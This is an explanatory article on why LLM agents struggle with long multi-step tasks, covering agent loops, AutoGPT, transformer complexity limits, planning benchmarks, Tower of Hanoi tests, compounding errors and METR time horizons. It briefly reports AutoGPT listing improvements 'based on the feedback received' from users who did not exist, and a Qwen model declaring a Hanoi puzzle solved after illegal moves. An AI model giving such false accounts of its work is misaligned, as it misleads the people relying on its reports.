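# Limits of large language models as autonomous actors: multi-step tasks, unexpected situations and the cost of prompt engineering

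## What is a language model doing when it acts on its own?

A large language model is a computer program that calculates what text is likely to follow a given passage. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on such models. Since 2023, developers have increasingly used them as agents, giving a model a goal and some tools, such as a web browser or access to files, and leaving it to work through the task with little or no human help. Results vary widely. In a long task, a small error can affect many later steps. The model may also meet situations that its instructions don't cover, and the instructions themselves take work to write. Much of this difficulty comes from what the model computes and from what other software has to add before it can act.

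### From the next token to a finished answer

The model works on tokens, which are words or fragments of words. A thousand tokens come to roughly 750 English words. Given a text of tokens x₁ to xₜ, the model computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next, written P(xₜ₊₁ | x₁, …, xₜ). After "We took a taxi to the", the token "airport" might get 40%, "station" 20%, and thousands of other tokens small shares of the rest. Software then picks one token, usually by a random draw weighted by these probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again on the longer text. A 500-word answer takes nearly 700 rounds. The procedure never changes a token after adding it, so the model can correct a mistake only in the text that follows.

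Developers first train a model on this prediction task using a very large amount of text. After this training alone, the model may continue a question with more questions, because the text it learned from includes lists of questions. Developers then train it further on example dialogues and human ratings, which makes a helpful reply the likely continuation.

The prompt is the text that the model receives. Besides what the user typed, it usually includes standing instructions from the company that runs the service, attached documents and the conversation so far. The model stores nothing from one call to the next. When a chatbot seems to remember a remark from ten minutes ago, the software has sent the remark again. All of this has to fit into the context window, the limited stretch of text that a model can read at once, including its own earlier output. The standard version of GPT-4, OpenAI's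 leading model of March 2023, had a window of about 8,000 tokens, or some 6,000 words. Several current models take a million tokens.

In single-prompt use, a language model receives one prompt and gives one answer, with no tools, no feedback from the world and no second call. Suppose an employee returns from a month of travel with 38 photos of receipts and an expense sheet of 40 rows, and has to check that each row has a receipt and that the amounts agree. The employee attaches everything, asks for a list of discrepancies and gets one. If a smudge on a dinner receipt makes €61.80 look like €67.80, the list may include a discrepancy that does not exist. If the hotel charged in Swiss francs while the sheet is in euros, the list will contain either a note that the exchange rate is missing or, worse, a plausible rate for the wrong day. The model cannot enlarge the photo or look up the rate, because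 in single-prompt use it can only produce text.

How much a model can do within those limits has changed a great deal since 2022. Models then typically answered straight away, so the verdict on row 1 came out before any working. Users found that asking a model to think step by step improved its results in arithmetic and logic, because the working became part of the text on which later tokens depended. A reasoning model does this without being asked, because its developers have trained it to write out long intermediate working before it answers. OpenAI brought the approach to market with its o1 model in September 2024. Developers train these models by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts many problems, a checker marks the results, and the kind of working that led to right answers becomes more likely. This method suits subjects where software can mark the answers. Epoch AI's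 *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* found the recent acceleration in programming and mathematics, and cautioned that work that is harder to check may not have sped up in the same way.

So "one prompt" now covers thousands of tokens of working that the user may never see. With the receipts, a reasoning model can pair rows with photos, notice a gap of €6.00 at the dinner and reconsider whether the smudged digit is a 1, all before the first line of its answer. It still has no exchange rate. A finding from 2022 about what one prompt cannot do is a finding about a much shorter piece of work, and it may not hold today. (Chat services blur the picture further, since a single typed message can now set off searches and file operations behind the scenes. That is no longer single-prompt use. It is an agent at work.)

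### A loop around the model

An agent is a language model that software runs in a loop: the model chooses an action, sees the result and chooses again. The programmer Simon Willison defines it as something that "runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal". The ordinary software around the model, which stores the instructions, runs the tools and feeds results back, goes by the name of harness or scaffold. Stripped down, it does this:

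```
context = instructions + list of tools + task
repeat, up to a set limit:
    output = model(context)
    if output is a final answer: stop
    result = run the tool that output asks for
    context = context + output + result
```

The model still works by predicting the next token. Because the prompt lists the tools and the format for using them, and because training has included many such cases, a likely continuation can be a short structured request to open a certain file. The application, not the model, then checks the request, executes it and sends back the result. PromptLayer's *How to build an Anthropic agent loop*, a software vendor's guide, describes this arrangement as "your application owns the loop". Commercial agents add a good deal to this loop but keep its basic structure. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes it as the core logic of Codex CLI, OpenAI's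 programming agent.

Anthropic's *Building effective agents* distinguishes agents, in which the model's output determines what happens next and how many steps there will be, from workflows, in which a programmer fixes the path in advance. A program can therefore call a model several times and still be a workflow, for example when one call drafts an outline and the next writes the document from it.

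The model does the receipts chore again, this time with tools for listing a folder, opening an image, reading a spreadsheet, keeping notes, running a calculation and searching the web. On the first call, the context contains the instructions, the tool list and the employee's request. The model outputs a request to list the folder, and the harness runs it and adds 38 file names to the context. On the second call, the model reads all of this and requests the spreadsheet, which adds 40 rows. Over the next 38 rounds, the agent opens the photos one at a time and writes the date, merchant and amount of each into a notes file. It then runs a calculation to match the notes with the rows and finds 35 matches, leaving three receipts and five rows unmatched.

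The loop is useful for the items that didn't match at first. The dinner is €67.80 in the agent's notes but €61.80 on the sheet, so the agent enlarges the photo, checks it again and corrects the note. It looks up the exchange rate for the date of the hotel bill, and the converted amount matches. The third receipt is a train ticket from 3 April that the employee entered as 4 March. Two rows have no receipt, so the agent finishes by listing them and the wrong date for the employee to resolve.

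None of this required a better model than the one used with the single prompt. The exchange rate in the context was now an observation rather than a guess. The growing context recorded what the agent had already done, and the notes file would have remained available even if the context had filled up. A mismatch between two numbers led the agent to open the photo again and correct its misreading. But if the employee had mistakenly typed €67.80 into the sheet, that number would have matched the misreading, and the agent would have had no reason to check the photo again.

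The loop also costs more. Every call sends the whole context again, so if each of 45 calls adds 1,000 tokens, the last one reads 45,000 tokens and all 45 together read just over a million. Harnesses therefore have to manage the context as well as the tools. InfoQ's *OpenAI Begins Article Series on Codex CLI Internals* (2026) notes that the Codex loop has strategies for managing context and for making better use of the prompt cache, which saves the provider from processing the same opening text twice. Anthropic warns that autonomy brings higher costs and the potential for compounding errors, and it tells developers that one well-prepared call is enough for many applications.

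Companies nonetheless sell products that do this sort of chore. Anthropic launched one, Cowork, in January 2026. Users give it access to a folder. Axios' *Anthropic's Claude advances on more office worker tasks* (2026) includes the example of making a spreadsheet of expenses from a pile of screenshots.

### AutoGPT and the agents of 2023

The idea reached a wide audience three years before that, with AutoGPT. Toran Bruce Richards, the founder of the video game company Significant Gravitas, released it on 30 March 2023, about two weeks after GPT-4 came out. Significant Gravitas' *Auto-GPT* described a program that "chains together LLM 'thoughts'" to reach whatever goal the user sets. The user typed in a name, a role and up to five goals. GPT-4 then drew up tasks, ranked them and worked through them with web search and file tools, while the harness saved notes outside the context window. AutoGPT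 soon became the top trending project on GitHub, the site where programmers share code.

People who tried AutoGPT were less impressed. Avram Piltch, reviewing it for Tom's Hardware in April 2023, asked for a three-page website for an invented web design firm and specified that the firm collects no user data. After 45 minutes and dozens of steps, he had three files, one of them a privacy policy stating that the firm may collect several types of personal information. In another session, AutoGPT was writing a Windows tutorial, and its output included a plan to test the draft on a sample group of users. About ten seconds later, the output listed improvements "based on the feedback received", although there were no users. Piltch also asked BabyAGI, a similar program from the same weeks, to write five tutorials. It wrote one, replaced the whole task list and started again at number one, repeating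 this until he stopped it.

When Auto-GPT repeated itself, the user paid for every step. Jina AI's *Auto-GPT Unmasked* pointed out that each step needed a call to GPT-4, often with as much text as the model would take. At the prices of the time, $0.03 per thousand tokens in and $0.06 per thousand out, a step with 7,000 tokens in and 1,000 out cost 27 cents. Fifty such steps cost $13.50, whether or not the task got done. Analytics India Magazine quoted one user who had tried a few tasks and seen the program "get stuck in a loop and make me literally pay for it".

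AutoGPT had the loop, but it often lacked the real feedback and the memory that make a loop useful. The feedback from the imaginary users went into the context just as a real tool result would have. Anthropic's later guide calls it crucial that an agent get "ground truth" from its environment at each step, which guards against this failure. Once the record of finished work had dropped out of a small context window, the model could easily propose the same work again on the next call. Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, blamed the finite window when such agents went "off the rails".

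Even the harsher critics expected agents to improve. In *On AutoGPT*, an essay from April 2023, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz wrote that the program had so far accomplished "absolutely nothing", though he then acknowledged some market research. He still predicted rapid improvement because nobody had tried the obvious fixes. Piltch thought that agents would get better as the models did.

The usual measure of how well a model acts on its own is its time horizon. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, defines this as the length of task, in skilled-human time, that a model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50% or 80%. In May 2026, when METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its chart, it warned that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model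 capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported that public models' abilities relevant to AI research were growing fast and becoming harder to measure. Models lag more in work that calls for judgement than in coding. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR's staff found none of the evaluations that models designed for them useful, although they rated the newest models "borderline above the bar" at such design work, up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier.

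## Why is one prompt often not enough for a goal with many steps?

Agents handle long tasks by calling a model many times. When one prompt asks for the whole task, the answer often starts well and then goes wrong. This can happen for three reasons. The model does a fixed amount of computation for each token, even if the problem needs more. It receives no new information about the world while it writes. It may also choose steps that look sensible without predicting their results.

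### A fixed amount of computation per token

Suppose five cups stand in a row, A B C D E, and are swapped by position: first and third, second and fifth, then first and fourth. To find where the cups end up, most people track the order after each swap, which gives C B A D E, then C E A D B, then D E A C B. Each order depends on the one before it, so 1,000 swaps take 1,000 steps in a row.

Nearly all large language models are transformers, neural networks that pass text through a fixed stack of layers, often several dozen. Each layer processes all positions in the text at once, but the layers run one after another. A longer list of swaps gives each layer more to process in parallel but adds no layers. If the model has to name the final order immediately, it can use only as many sequential steps for 1,000 swaps as for three.

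One shortcut is to combine neighbouring swaps in pairs, then combine the pairs, and so on, which cuts 1,000 steps to about ten rounds. A million swaps would still need twenty rounds, so any fixed number of layers is too few for a long enough sequence unless a better shortcut exists.

Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, made this precise. Their starting point was an earlier result of theirs: a transformer that answers immediately can solve only problems in a class called TC⁰. These are the problems that circuits of a fixed depth can solve, where a gate may read any number of inputs and take a majority vote among them, and where the number of gates grows no faster than some power of the input length. Tracking five cups belongs to a class called NC¹, in which the depth may grow with the logarithm of the length, as in the pairing trick.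 It is also one of the hardest problems in that class, so a TC⁰ method for the cups would yield one for everything in NC¹. (Three or four cups would not do for this argument, because fixed-depth circuits can track those.)

The transformer must therefore fail on long enough lists if TC⁰ and NC¹ are different. Most specialists assume they are, but *Ceiling of a Task* (He, Fan and colleagues, 2026) still listed the question as open in September 2026. It may not stay open for long. Scott Aaronson reported in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT* (2026) that AI systems at OpenAI and Anthropic proved several long-sought lower bounds in November. A lower bound shows that a problem needs at least a certain amount of computation.

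Writing the steps out changes the picture, because every new token sends the text through the whole stack again. A model that writes down the order of the cups after each swap only ever has to apply one swap to the latest line. Researchers call such written working a chain of thought. For a problem of length n and a chain of t(n) tokens, Merrill and Sabharwal proved that, up to logarithmic factors,

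TIME(t(n)) ⊆ CoT(t(n)) ⊆ TIME(t(n)² + n²).

Here CoT(t(n)) is the set of problems that some transformer can solve with t(n) tokens of working, and TIME(…) is the set that a conventional step-by-step computer can solve in the given number of steps. The left half means that some transformer can do whatever such a computer does in t steps, using about t tokens of working. The right half limits how much more a transformer could do with that many tokens.

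So a chain about as long as the list of swaps is enough for the cups. Chains whose length grows polynomially with the input allow transformers to solve exactly the problems in P, the class that computer scientists usually treat as tractable. Chains that grow only with the logarithm of the input, around ten tokens for 1,000 swaps, add very little by comparison, and Merrill and Sabharwal could not name a concrete problem that they help with.

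These proofs show that a suitable transformer exists, but training may not produce it. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026) describes connecting such results with the behaviour of trained models as a central challenge.

He and colleagues tried to make that connection. They trained small transformers on a close relative of the cups problem, which uses the 60 arrangements of five objects that an even number of swaps can produce. Models that learned to write the running result after each step got every answer right on sequences of up to 128 steps. When the researchers replaced the written working with filler, accuracy fell to between 1.5% and 1.9%, close to the 1.7% expected from blind guessing. Without any working, models with two layers could follow about 8 steps, those with four layers about 30, and those with eight layers about 110.

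Ordinary open models did much worse on the same problem written in words. They read a description of an object's rotations and had to give its final orientation out of 60 possibilities. With its full chain of thought, Alibaba's Qwen3-32B was right 62% of the time after four rotations and 29% of the time after eight. Without a chain of thought, no Qwen3 model got above 3%, even after four rotations.

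He and colleagues say this agrees with their theory, but the theory does not require a failure at four steps. An eight-layer network handled over a hundred steps, and Qwen3-32B has far more layers. The Qwen models also did just as badly on versions of the problem that fixed-depth circuits can solve. They had enough layers for four rotations but had not learned a way to do the task in one pass. For problems of everyday size, that failure to learn probably matters more than the mathematical limit.

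### No feedback while writing

More working is no help if the missing fact isn't in the prompt, like the exchange rate for the hotel receipt.

Suppose someone asks a model for all the commands needed to move a company's website to a new server. The commands depend on whether the new machine has the right version of the database and enough disk space, and whether the old one runs a nightly job that nobody wrote down. A technician would check these things, but a single answer has to either assume them or cover every case. Ten yes-or-no unknowns have 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible combinations. A sensible plan would need far fewer branches, because many of the unknowns won't affect one another, but an agent that checks as it goes only has to deal with the combination that actually exists.

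The person writing the prompt must also know which ten things to ask about, but the useful information is often an error message that nobody expected.

Acting can also expose mistakes. In the Tower of Hanoi puzzle, the player moves a stack of disks from one of three pegs to another, one disk at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. *BeyondBench* (2025), a set of reasoning tests, includes an attempt at seven disks by Qwen3-4B, a small model, without extended reasoning. Solving the puzzle with seven disks takes at least 127 moves. The first 22 moves were correct, but the 23rd put disk 5 on a peg that held the smaller disk 3. The model then produced 40 more lines of invalid moves, and its output ended at move 63 with a statement that all the disks had arrived.

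A real tower, or a few lines of software that know the rules, would have refused move 23. That would not have told the model which move was right, but it would have shown that something was wrong, and 40 pointless moves would not have followed. In the single answer, the illegal move simply became part of the text that later moves built on. (Errors left in the context can also make further errors more likely, which is a separate difficulty in long tasks.)

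The Tower of Hanoi has no hidden information, so a model could catch its own mistakes without feedback by writing down what is on each peg after every move. It can't do the same for the server, because it can't work out how much disk space is free by reasoning alone.

### Plausible steps and planning

Planning means choosing a sequence of actions by working out their consequences before acting. A chess player who takes an undefended queen and is checkmated two moves later chose a move that looked good without planning. Language models learn to continue text in likely ways, and a likely next step is often a good one. People disagree about whether models do anything more than this.

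Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Why Reasoning Fails to Plan* that step-by-step reasoning is greedy, meaning that it picks whatever scores best at the current step. They tested the idea on knowledge graphs, which are networks of facts where, for example, a film links to its director and the director to a place of birth. To find the currency of the country where a film's director was born, an agent has to follow several links in the right order.

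The researchers removed most of the usual difficulties. Each question came with a piece of the graph that was certain to contain a correct path, and following a link always had the same result. They kept the model the same within each comparison and changed only how it chose the next link:

- With single-step choice, the agent follows the link that scores best right now.
- Beam search keeps several of the best-scoring partial paths instead of one.
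- Lookahead tries out short continuations before choosing.
- FLARE, the researchers' own method, simulates many continuations (three steps deep by default), scores each path as a whole and uses those scores to rate the first step. The agent then takes that one step and plans again.

They also built traps, links that scored well immediately but led away from the answer. The table shows how often each method chose a trap at the first step, when it made its first error on average, and how often it recovered. The last column shows the average accuracy on CWQ, which had the lowest scores of the three question sets they used.

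| Method | Fell for first-step trap | First error at step | Recovered after first error | Accuracy on CWQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single step | 55.6% | 1.6 | 5.4% | 59.8% |
| Beam search | 71.9% | 2.0 | 11.4% | 63.3% |
| Lookahead | 23.6% | 2.8 | 22.4% | 66.5% |
| FLARE | 17.8% | 3.2 | 29.7% | 71.8% |

Single-step agents usually went wrong at the first or second link and almost never recovered. Beam search made the traps worse because it kept more candidate paths but still ranked them by how good they looked so far. When the researchers forced a correct first step, all the methods performed about equally well, and when they forced the trap, all of them failed. Most of the difference between the methods therefore came from a single early decision. Even FLARE recovered from fewer than a third of its errors, so its advantage came as much from avoiding errors as from recovering from them.

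Lookahead also made up for some difference in model size. In one agent framework, the small LLaMA 8B with FLARE scored 85.6% on WebQSP, an easier question set, while GPT-4o scored 78.3% when choosing one step at a time. On CWQ, the two scored nearly the same.

Wang and colleagues add a proof that greedy choice can be arbitrarily bad. It needs only two actions. The action with the better score leads to nothing, and the other leads one step later to a reward of M, which can be as large as one likes. An agent that goes by the scores gets 0, and an agent that looks one step ahead gets M. Deeper lookahead has the same weakness further out. If an agent looks k steps ahead in a task of H steps, and rewards of size R lie just beyond its view, it can lose at least

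R × ⌊(H − 1)/(k + 1)⌋,

where the brackets mean rounding down. Looking 3 steps ahead in a task of 21 steps, it could miss five such rewards.

The argument depends on what goes into the score for a step, which the proof allows to ignore everything that happens later. A language model's judgement surely does not ignore it entirely. Models are trained on many accounts of people planning things, and a model can rate a step as plausible precisely because such steps tend to work out. The proof establishes that a plausible step can be a terrible one, and the experiment shows that this happens when researchers have set traps, but neither measures how common such traps are in ordinary work. The knowledge-graph tests also used LLaMA and GPT-4o models, which do not write out long reasoning before they answer.

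Lookahead requires some way of knowing what each step would lead to. In a graph, software can follow a link and come back, but an agent can't take back an email to a customer after reading the reply. It would have to predict the reply before sending the email, and if the prediction is wrong, even a careful plan will be based on a false assumption.

### Multiplication and the Tower of Hanoi

In two well-known tests, models had to carry out long procedures whose rules they already knew. The earlier, by Dziri and colleagues in 2023, included multi-digit multiplication. Multiplying 47 by 36 on paper takes four products of single digits, then carries and a final sum. Two five-digit numbers take 25 such products and many more carries, some of which depend on others. Dziri and colleagues drew each calculation as a graph, with arrows from each intermediate result to the results that depend on it.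 Merrill and Sabharwal report that GPT-4 did worse as these graphs got deeper. According to Wang and colleagues, Dziri and colleagues suspected that many of the correct answers were lucky pattern matches. Planning tests with renamed objects have raised the same suspicion.

GPT-4's multiplication errors in 2023 were evidence of what that model had learned, rather than of the limit on computation per token. Multiplication is in TC⁰, as He and colleagues note in their overview of these classes, so fixed-depth circuits can multiply numbers of any length. In principle, a transformer might therefore multiply large numbers in one pass, but training may not find the method. In one of He and colleagues' experiments, small models reached only 25% without written working on a problem that a fixed-depth circuit can solve perfectly. GPT-4's errors matter little in practice now, since an agent can use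 a calculator.

*The Illusion of Thinking*, from researchers at Apple, caused a bigger argument in June 2025. It tested reasoning models on puzzles that the researchers could enlarge step by step. The Tower of Hanoi suits this well because n disks need exactly 2ⁿ − 1 moves. The player has to move all the smaller disks to the spare peg, move the largest disk, and then move all the smaller ones again to put them back on top. Each extra disk therefore doubles the number of moves and adds one. Seven disks take 127 moves, ten take 1,023 and fifteen take 32,767.

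*The Illusion of Thinking* (2025) mainly compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without extended thinking, and DeepSeek's reasoning model R1 with its ordinary model V3, allowing up to 64,000 tokens. According to a later retest, *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), the reasoning models handled the opening moves, but beyond about eight disks they got sharply worse, breaking rules and returning to earlier positions. They also wrote fewer tokens on the hardest puzzles, although these needed more. On the easiest puzzles, models without extended thinking often did better.

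Apple's researchers then put the complete solution method into the prompt, but the models still failed to carry it out at roughly the same number of disks as before. This is perhaps their most informative result, because it suggests that finding a plan was not the main difficulty.

*Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025) objected that the failures came from the test's requirement to list every move. The strength of this objection depends on the length of the list. If each move takes ten tokens, nine disks need 511 moves, or about 5,000 tokens, which is far below the limit. Thirteen disks would need about 82,000 tokens, which is over it.

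*Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* (2025) describes a more demanding format, in which the model repeats the full sequence of moves at each step, so the total output grows with the square of the number of moves. Seven disks would require 8,128 listed moves, or about 81,000 tokens, and the budget would run out at about the point where the models began to fail. But when Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek models had to give a complete solution in one pass in the paper's own tests, no answer was cut off, which suggests that the models were using less text than this. Output length can explain failures on very tall towers, but not an illegal move partway through a shorter one.

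Another complaint concerned River Crossing, a puzzle in which pairs of people must cross a river in a small boat under rules about who may be left with whom. Some of the larger versions had no solution, so a model would fail them whatever it wrote. This was a real flaw, but it doesn't affect the Hanoi result. The Tower of Hanoi has a solution for any number of disks, which is why *Limits of Emergent Reasoning* used no other puzzle.

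The *Comment* also changed the question. Instead of the moves, it asked for a program in the language Lua that would print the solution for 15 disks. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 did this with very high accuracy and in under 5,000 tokens, in what the *Comment* called preliminary testing. Such a program is very short:

```
solve(n, from, to, spare):
    if n is 0: stop
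    solve(n - 1, from, spare, to)
    print "move disk n from", from, "to", to
    solve(n - 1, spare, to, from)
```

It is also a standard exercise in programming courses, so the models had probably seen it many times. Their success shows that they could state a method for a computer to carry out the 32,767 moves. That is enough for an agent that can run code, but it doesn't show whether a model can follow a long procedure by itself.

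The *Comment* makes a stronger argument about the choice of puzzle. A puzzle with a long solution isn't necessarily difficult. Each move in the Tower of Hanoi follows from a simple rule, with no real alternatives to consider. Blocks World, where the task is to rearrange stacks of blocks, has much shorter solutions, but finding the shortest one is NP-hard, which means that no known method does it efficiently in every case. The Hanoi test therefore mostly measures whether a model can repeat an easy step hundreds of times without a mistake, and shows little about its ability to look ahead. A later experiment managed over a million moves by giving each move its own small prompt.

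### What reasoning models have changed

Reasoning models largely get around the limit on computation per token by writing more tokens. A study by He and colleagues tested whether the written working really does this job. They let open reasoning models finish their working on mathematics problems, replaced it with filler and then forced an answer. Accuracy fell by 52 to 60 percentage points on the MATH-500 competition problems. On the harder AIME 2024 problems, Qwen3-32B's accuracy fell by 82 points. Shuffling the sentences of the working had almost no effect on accuracy, because the answer was still readable, but shuffling the individual tokens reduced accuracy as much as deleting all the working.

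The model's written reasoning still has to be long enough for the problem, each line has to be right, and someone has to pay for the computation. Qwen3-32B wrote out its reasoning about the eight rotations but got most of them wrong. Merrill and Sabharwal pointed out in 2023 that running a large model for the longest chains in their theory would probably be impractical.

The tendency to pick a plausible step without looking further has shrunk too, though the evidence is thinner. Wang and colleagues ran one comparison outside their knowledge graphs, in ALFWorld, a text-based simulation of household chores. An agent using ReAct, a 2022 prompting method that alternates written reasoning with actions, completed 61.3% of the tasks. With FLARE added, it completed 77.8%. But a model trained by reinforcement learning to think before acting reached 77.4% without separate planning software. Wang and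 colleagues credit it with partial lookahead. This result fits poorly with their paper's title, since the trained model did almost as well as the agent with explicit planning. The test doesn't show whether the same would be true in much longer tasks.

Longer reasoning does not supply facts that are missing from the prompt. A reasoning model may be better at detecting that the prompt omits how much space is left on the server, and its answer may point out the gap instead of giving an invented figure. With a single prompt, the model can't go further, because someone still has to check the server.

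## How do small mistakes ruin a long task?

An agent can choose the right next step and still carry it out wrongly. It may misread a digit, run a command in the wrong folder or overlook an instruction from an hour earlier. Such slips are rare enough to ignore in a short task. A long task has more steps where they can occur, and more later work depends on each result.

### The arithmetic of compounding errors

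In the simplest model, a task has n steps and the agent gets each one right with probability p. The outcome of one step doesn't affect the next, and any error ruins the whole task. The chance of success is then

pⁿ.

The receipts chore took about 45 calls to the model. If each call goes right 99% of the time, all 45 go right 64% of the time. With 100 steps the figure is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%, and with 500 steps it is below 1%. Solving pⁿ = s for n gives the number of steps at which success has fallen to a chosen level s:

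n = ln s / ln p.

| Success rate per step | Steps at 80% success | Steps at 50% success |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 2 | 7 |
| 99% | 22 | 69 |
| 99.9% | 223 | 693 |
| 99.99% | 2,231 | 6,931 |

Once p is high, each further nine (going from 99% to 99.9%, for example) makes the feasible task ten times longer. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) draw the optimistic conclusion that small gains in step accuracy can greatly lengthen the tasks an agent can complete. An agent needs a step success rate of 98.9% to complete 64 steps half the time, and 99.5% to complete 128. That gain of 0.6 points would look small on a test of short questions, but it doubles the length of the tasks the agent can complete half the time.

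Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, had drawn the opposite conclusion in March 2023, in a talk with a slide titled "Autoregressive LLMs are Doomed". (An autoregressive model produces each token from the ones before it.) He argued that every new token has some chance of taking the answer off course and the model can't take a token back, so the chance of a correct answer must shrink exponentially as the answer gets longer. Sinha and colleagues point out that this kind of argument assumes that the error rate stays constant from step to step and that the model never corrects itself.

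The argument that small errors compound does not hold for single tokens. If each of the nearly 700 tokens in a 500-word answer had a 1% chance of ruining it, fewer than one such answer in a thousand would be right. Yet reasoning models write many thousands of tokens, and this improves their results on hard problems. Most tokens evidently carry no such risk, since there are many good ways to word a sentence and a later line can correct an earlier one.

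The argument has more force when the steps are actions, but errors in actions are often repairable too. If an agent makes errors at rate e and repairs a share r of them in time, lasting errors occur at a rate of e × (1 − r). With a 1% error rate and 90% of errors repaired, only 0.1% of steps do lasting damage, and the task length at which the agent has a 50% chance of success rises from 69 steps to 693. Making a tenth as many mistakes would have the same effect, and an ordinary test suite might make this level of repair possible. Repairing half of the errors raises the length to only 138 steps.

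To repair an error, the agent has to notice it before too much depends on it, undo it, and avoid breaking anything else. The misread dinner receipt met these conditions because the amount on the expense sheet didn't match. Whether errors ruin a long task therefore depends on how often agents catch them, which can't be calculated from the formula.

### A half-life for agents?

Real tasks don't come with a reliable count of steps. Toby Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, measured their length by the time a skilled human needs, using METR's results on 170 tasks, mostly in software. Ord proposed that an agent has the same chance of failing in each minute of this human time. Success then declines with length like the number of atoms in a radioactive sample:

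S(t) = 2^(−t/T₅₀).

Here S(t) is the success rate on tasks of length t, and T₅₀ is the 50% time horizon, which acts as the agent's half-life. Doubling the length of a task squares the success rate, so an agent with a 50% chance of completing one day's work has a 25% chance of completing two days' work in a row.

In the half-life model, the time horizon at one success rate also determines the horizons at all other rates. The 80% horizon should be ln 0.8 / ln 0.5 ≈ 0.32 times the 50% horizon, the 90% horizon about a seventh of it, and the 99% horizon about a seventieth. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model in the original data, had horizons of 59 minutes at 50% and 15 minutes at 80%. Ord considered that ratio of 0.25 close enough to 0.32, given the noise.

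GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, fits the half-life model less well. In METR's tests it had a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes, from which the half-life model predicts an 80% horizon of 44 minutes. The measured 80% horizon was 25 minutes, so GPT-5 was worse at fairly short tasks than its performance on two-hour tasks would suggest.

Part of the gap may be noise. *tdko's shortform*, on LessWrong, reports that METR's range for GPT-5 was about 1 to 4.5 hours for the 50% horizon and 8 to 65 minutes for the 80% horizon. A true 80% horizon of 44 minutes is within that range, so GPT-5's result alone can't refute the model.

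Another explanation is that tasks of the same length aren't equally hard for an agent. In METR's tests on tasks that take a human between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of the tasks, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. METR normally runs each task six times. If GPT-5 had a 50% chance of success on every task, it would succeed all six times on only about one task in 64.

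Such a mixture can produce the low ratio by itself. If an agent has a half-life of 30 minutes on half of the tasks and 20 hours on the other half, its 50% horizon across all tasks is 118 minutes and its 80% horizon is 21 minutes. The ratio is 0.18, the same as GPT-5's, even though the failure rate stays constant within each task.

The third possibility is that the failure rate really does fall as a task goes on, perhaps because an agent that has understood the problem and set up its tools has the riskiest part behind it. Hamilton (2026) reanalysed METR's data with a Weibull distribution, a standard tool in studies of survival and wear, which allows the rate to change. In terms of the 50% horizon, it can be written

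S(t) = 2^(−(t/T₅₀)^κ).

With κ = 1, this is Ord's half-life model. A κ above 1 describes something that wears out, such as a car part, and a κ below 1 describes something that becomes less likely to fail the longer it has lasted. Hamilton found κ below 1 for every model, mostly between 0.6 and 0.9 for the leading ones. Newer models failed less often at every task length, but their κ had not clearly changed.

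This convinced Ord, who gave up the constant rate in February 2026. Ord still regards the choice of curve as open in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*. Hamilton's Weibull fits the data about as well as the logistic curve that METR uses, with each curve fitting better for seven models. Hamilton also stresses that the data can't separate a task's length from its difficulty. Ord had already warned in 2025 that a mixture of easy and hard tasks would look like a falling failure rate, as in the example above. A κ below 1 is good evidence against one constant rate for all tasks, but weak evidence that any single run becomes safer as it goes on.

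Humans differ even more from the half-life model, with a κ of about 0.37. In METR's data, they succeeded about half the time on tasks that took an hour and a half. If their failure rate were constant, they would succeed on about 6% of 12-hour tasks, but they succeeded on more than 20%. Perhaps people are better at correcting earlier mistakes. But the human curve also combines people of different ability, which would slow its decline even if nobody corrected any mistakes.

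The choice of curve matters most for work that must be right nearly every time. For an agent with GPT-5's 50% horizon, the 99% horizon is about 2 minutes if the failure rate is constant and about 7 seconds if κ = 0.6. METR doesn't report a 99% horizon because measuring it would take many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few faulty tasks could distort the result.

### A hundred sums in a row

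METR's curves compare different tasks, so they can't show whether an agent becomes more or less reliable during one run. Sinha and colleagues designed an experiment that could. To test execution alone, they gave the model the plan and the knowledge it needed, which ruled out bad planning and missing knowledge as causes of failure. The knowledge was a dictionary in the prompt of 100 five-letter words, each with a whole number between −99 and 99. The plan came as one word per turn, and the model had to look up that word's number and add it to a running total. If "chair" is 17, "plant" is −42 and "river" is 63, the correct totals are 17, −25 and 38.

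All but the smallest models got the first turn right almost every time. But when they had to answer without written working, even the best of them, Qwen3-32B, made a mistake within 15 turns in more than half of its attempts. At a constant accuracy of 99% per turn, it would have taken 69 turns to reach that failure rate. The models were nearly perfect at looking up a number and at adding two numbers when the researchers tested each skill separately. They had difficulty doing both while keeping the total up to date.

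The models also became less accurate in later turns. Sinha and colleagues counted a turn as correct if the new total followed from the previous one, so an old error did not count again. Accuracy fell either because the conversation had become long or because the models' own earlier mistakes were affecting them.

To separate these causes, the researchers replaced the model's earlier answers with invented ones, made a chosen share of them wrong, and measured accuracy at turn 100. Even when all the earlier answers were correct, accuracy was lower at turn 100 than at the start, so length alone did some harm. Accuracy fell further as the researchers increased the share of wrong answers.

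Self-conditioning is a model's tendency to make more mistakes when its context contains its own earlier mistakes. This makes sense for a program that predicts likely text, because after a long list of wrong sums, another wrong sum is a plausible continuation. Very large models, with more than 200 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), performed well after 100 turns of correct history, but wrong answers in the history still made them less accurate.

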